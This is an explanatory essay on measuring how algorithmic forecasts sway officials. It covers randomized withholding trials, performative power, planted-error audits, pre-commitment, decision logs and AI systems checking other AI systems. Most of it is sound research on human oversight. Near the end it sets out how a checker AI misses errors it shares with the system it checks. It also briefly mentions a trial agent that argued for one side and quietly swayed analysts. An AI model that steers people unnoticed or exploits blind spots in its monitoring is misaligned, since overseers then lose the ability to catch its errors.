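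Officials inspect 40% of the factories whose forecasts they saw and 25% of the rest, so the forecasts have an influence of 15 percentage points. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times 0.60}{5000}+\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{5000}}\approx 0.018,$$

or about 2 points either way. With only 200 factories the margin would be 13 points, too wide to distinguish a slight influence from a large one.

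The 15 points are a net figure. Some forecasts lead officials to inspect a factory they would have left alone, and others have the opposite effect. From the totals alone, the share of decisions that the forecasts changed could be anything from 15% to 65%. The forecasts on file narrow this down:

| Forecast on file | Factories in each half | Inspections, forecast seen | Inspections, forecast withheld | Influence |
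|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 1,700 (85%) | 800 (40%) | +45 points |
| Low risk | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 450 (15%) | −5 points |
| All | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 1,250 (25%) | +15 points |

The forecasts added at least 900 inspections and removed at least 150, so they changed at least 21% of decisions.

To learn whether the influence was good, the agency also has to count accidents. Suppose 8% of the factories in the withheld half have a serious accident within the year, compared with 6% of the others. The forecasts then prevented about 100 accidents among 5,000 factories and led to 750 extra inspections. The margin of error on that 2-point difference is about 1 point. The agency can also use the withheld half to check accuracy without the blind spot, because no forecast there could have affected an accident.

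The gap between the two halves can overstate or understate the forecasts' effect. If the agency can afford only 3,250 inspections a year, every extra visit to one half comes out of the other, and without any forecasts it would have inspected 32.5% of each. Officials may also learn from the forecasts they see and start noticing the same warning signs in other files, which shrinks the gap. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other reduces this second problem but requires many offices.

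Dependence on the forecasts can also distort the result. If officials slowly lose the skill of judging a factory unaided, accidents will rise in the half whose forecasts are withheld, and the forecasts will seem to prevent more accidents each year. The agency should therefore compare that half's results with its earlier ones as well as with the other half's.

The Wisconsin trial of risk assessments used much the same design, so a public institution can run such a trial. But nobody can hide a public forecast about a bank from half of its depositors, and a government that will decide only once on a flood barrier has no second case to compare it with.

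### When is withholding wrong?

If the agency doesn't yet know whether its forecasts help, withholding half of them doesn't deprive workers of any known benefit. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise and usually require it before they randomise patients. Showing an untested forecast to every official is also an experiment on the workers, but without a comparison group.

Withholding forecasts becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates that they prevent accidents. Once the agency has good reason to believe that the forecasts reduce accidents from 8% to 6%, hiding 5,000 of them for another year would mean about 100 more accidents. Hiding only 500 would mean about 10 more, and the agency could still measure the forecasts' influence on inspections to within about 4 points. But the margin of error on the accident rate would be about 2.4 points, larger than the 2-point effect.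 A small permanent trial is therefore a good way to monitor how far officials follow the forecasts, but it is poorly suited to confirming that they should.

Some forecasts should never be withheld at random. An official who learns that a dam will probably fail tonight has to warn the valley. The agency could exempt forecasts above some level of danger, but it would then learn nothing about the influence of its most alarming ones. Or it could introduce a new model office by office, in random order. Some officials would get the forecasts later, but no one would lose them, and few agencies could train every office at once anyway.

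### Performative power

The trial measures one instance of a more general quantity. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined it as the ability of a firm that runs an algorithm to cause change among the people who take part in its system. For each participant, one compares what happens under the firm's present conduct with what would happen if the firm acted differently, and averages the differences. Performative power is the largest average that any available alternative would produce:

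$$\mathrm{PP}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{a_0}(u)-z_a(u)\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of participants, $a_0$ the current conduct, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of alternatives, and $z_a(u)$ what happens to participant $u$ under $a$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example is how far a traffic service could shift traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

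The factory trial compared giving the forecast only with withholding it, so its result is a minimum for how far forecasts could move inspections. That minimum is 21 points rather than 15 because the definition counts changes in both directions. Exaggerating every risk might move inspections further, but nobody should try that on real factories.

The definition covers what a firm could do, even if it never does it. The forecaster in the imaginary bank example could raise the bank's chance of failure from 15% to 90% by announcing 100% instead of 15%, so her performative power is at least 75 points even if she has never misused it. A regulator could use this estimate to decide which forecasters need close supervision before anything goes wrong. But a high figure doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a good flood warning should also have a lot of performative power.

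In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, monopolies have the most performative power. The ability to personalise increases this power, while competition and outside options reduce it. A firm with little of it can do no better than fit its existing data, but a firm with a lot can gain by steering people.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and part of the dispute was about how much a result's position matters. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page for each search. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people.

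Moving Google's top result down one place cut the clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. The effect on Bing was larger but less certain. These percentages are relative, so if 40 searchers in 100 normally clicked the top result, a 42% cut would leave about 23.

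The experiment had few participants, and a click matters much less than a decision about a factory. But the experiment is useful to overseers because it needed no help from Google. A public agency could similarly shuffle part of the ranked list its officials see and measure how much the order determines which files they open, even if the supplier refused to explain the ranking.

### Planting errors

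Offices that don't run trials often measure how often people agree with the system. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an external audit found that Spanish police officers followed a risk score for repeat domestic violence 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepted that the officers might have good reason to trust the tool, but asked how much independent judgement remained.

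Planted errors are more informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies measure how often their human approvers override deliberately flawed proposals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, and comparing the time they take with the time available. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

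This kind of test also has to include good forecasts. A reviewer who rejects 60 of 100 planted bad forecasts and 55 of 100 good ones barely distinguishes between them. The inspector should use closed cases or withdraw each bad forecast before anyone can act on it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Counting how often readers agreed with the system would have missed this and made the least reliable readers look the most cooperative. The system was a simulation with a high error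 rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

### Deciding before seeing the forecast

Under another measure, the official writes down her own decision before she sees the forecast. This should keep the forecast from becoming her starting point. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance, though people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, cites a trial with 70 clinicians in which AI as a second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%.

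The measure failed in a harder test. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the study fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half recorded their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first.

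The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the AI got worse. In the last block, those who had recorded their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, that gap is too uncertain to show that recording a view first does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Only 12.5% mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

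People who recorded a first view did not become less accurate in those views. They often identified the heart sound correctly, then switched to a wrong answer when they saw that the AI disagreed. They also lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

So the procedure failed to protect the decisions, but it left a record that a hospital could have used to spot the fault. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If a 90% accurate AI makes unrelated errors, its answers will differ from the doctors' initial answers in 26% of cases. If the AI starts getting every case wrong, they will differ in 80%. An auditor could see that jump without knowing the correct diagnoses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking this disagreement rate, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that someone other than the doctor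 should do it.

Recording a view first takes time on every case. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which would be a good reason to accept the delay even where it doesn't improve current decisions.

### Reasons, rival cases and outside sources

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several other ways to reduce deference. Designers can show a range instead of a single figure. Managers can keep workloads low enough that people have time to think, audit a sample of the cases where people agreed with the system, and require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

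In the northern housing office, officials wrote down reasons only when they rejected a score, so if a reason takes ten minutes to write, agreeing is always ten minutes quicker. The law professor Thomas Smith sees a danger in this imbalance even when the machine's advice is reliably better, according to the abstract of his essay reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Each act of deference may be sound, but over a career the habit may erode the abilities that human control depends on. Requiring reasons for accepting scores as well as rejecting them removes the imbalance, but busy officials may soon paste in the same sentence each time.

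A system could also present the best case for each option. In a November 2026 essay, which Heil (2026) summarises in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss suggests that a single persuasive recommendation may encourage deference, while competing approaches, each with its assumptions stated, may support judgement. This fits the farming trial, where the agent argued for one side, but what would have happened if it had presented competing cases is conjecture. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, so two explanations may not work either. A skilful case for a bad option could also mislead people.

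Consulting a source outside the system helps only if the system didn't choose the source. Heil describes a workshop where users of an AI assistant checked that its sources existed but not whether anyone had updated them that year, and no one had. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 researchers, several said that they check AI answers against the original publications. They also worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Reading those studies more carefully would not reveal the missing ones. For a river authority, an independent source might be a hydrologist who forms her own estimate before seeing the model's. On most days her estimate would duplicate the model's work, so her job is likely to be an early target for budget cuts.

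### What people saw

Most of these checks need a record of what advice people saw before they decided. The hospital with one free bed had the forecast and the decision on file, but nothing connecting them. A useful record would include the model version, the exact forecast, when the doctor opened it, what else was on her screen, and her decision before and after seeing the forecast.

Software has to create this record automatically. Few of the analysts in the farming trial mentioned the agent afterwards, so a form with a box for "advice consulted" would have missed most of its influence. The record alone can't show that a forecast changed a decision, but an inspector can use it to find every decision that followed a faulty forecast. This is especially useful when a model turns out to have been wrong for six months. The drawbacks are the storage required, some loss of privacy for the officials,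 and the risk that they will start writing with the auditor in mind.

### Expertise, independent judgement and effective authority

According to Heil, Foss names three conditions for real oversight. The reviewer needs expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. She needs independence of judgement, so that she considers alternatives instead of accepting the system's framing. She also needs effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. These conditions apply to both the official who uses a forecast and the inspector who checks the model, and an organisation can test for each.

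An oversight body can test people's expertise by giving them cases without the system and seeing how they do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that organisations should actively counteract the loss of skill that comes with long use of AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine. A permanent withholding trial would also provide some of that practice, since officials would have to judge perhaps one case in twenty unaided.

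Expertise doesn't guarantee independence, as the very experienced radiologists showed. Foss warns that reviewers who adopt the system's assumptions before looking at the evidence provide little scrutiny, however conscientious they are afterwards. Reviewers' first views, and how often they abandon them, are the best available measure of their independence.

The authority to reject a forecast depends partly on rules and partly on what happens to people who use it. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for reviewers independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers also need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. An inspector could check what happened to officials who rejected a forecast and turned out to be wrong. If their careers suffered while those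 who wrongly accepted forecasts did fine, the authority to reject forecasts is mostly formal.

### When AI checks AI

Few organisations can afford to have every forecast checked by people who meet all three conditions, so many will use a second AI system to check the first. This can work well for errors that the two systems don't share. Suppose 100 forecasts are badly wrong, and the second system catches 80% of the errors that aren't shared. If none are shared, it misses 20. But if 60 of the 100 come from a gap in the data that both systems learned from, it misses all 60 and 8 of the other 40, for a total of 68.

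Planted errors might not reveal the gap, because the people who invent them won't know about it either. The checker could then catch 80% of the planted errors while missing most of the real ones. Meanwhile, the official sees that a second system has approved the forecast, so she has less reason than before to look at it herself.

A random sample would help here. If the checker rejects no good forecasts, it passes 968 of the 1,000, and about 7% of those are wrong. A person who re-examined 100 of them would find about seven bad ones if she used evidence that neither system had supplied. The sample has to include forecasts that nobody flagged, because both systems may be making the same mistake on those.
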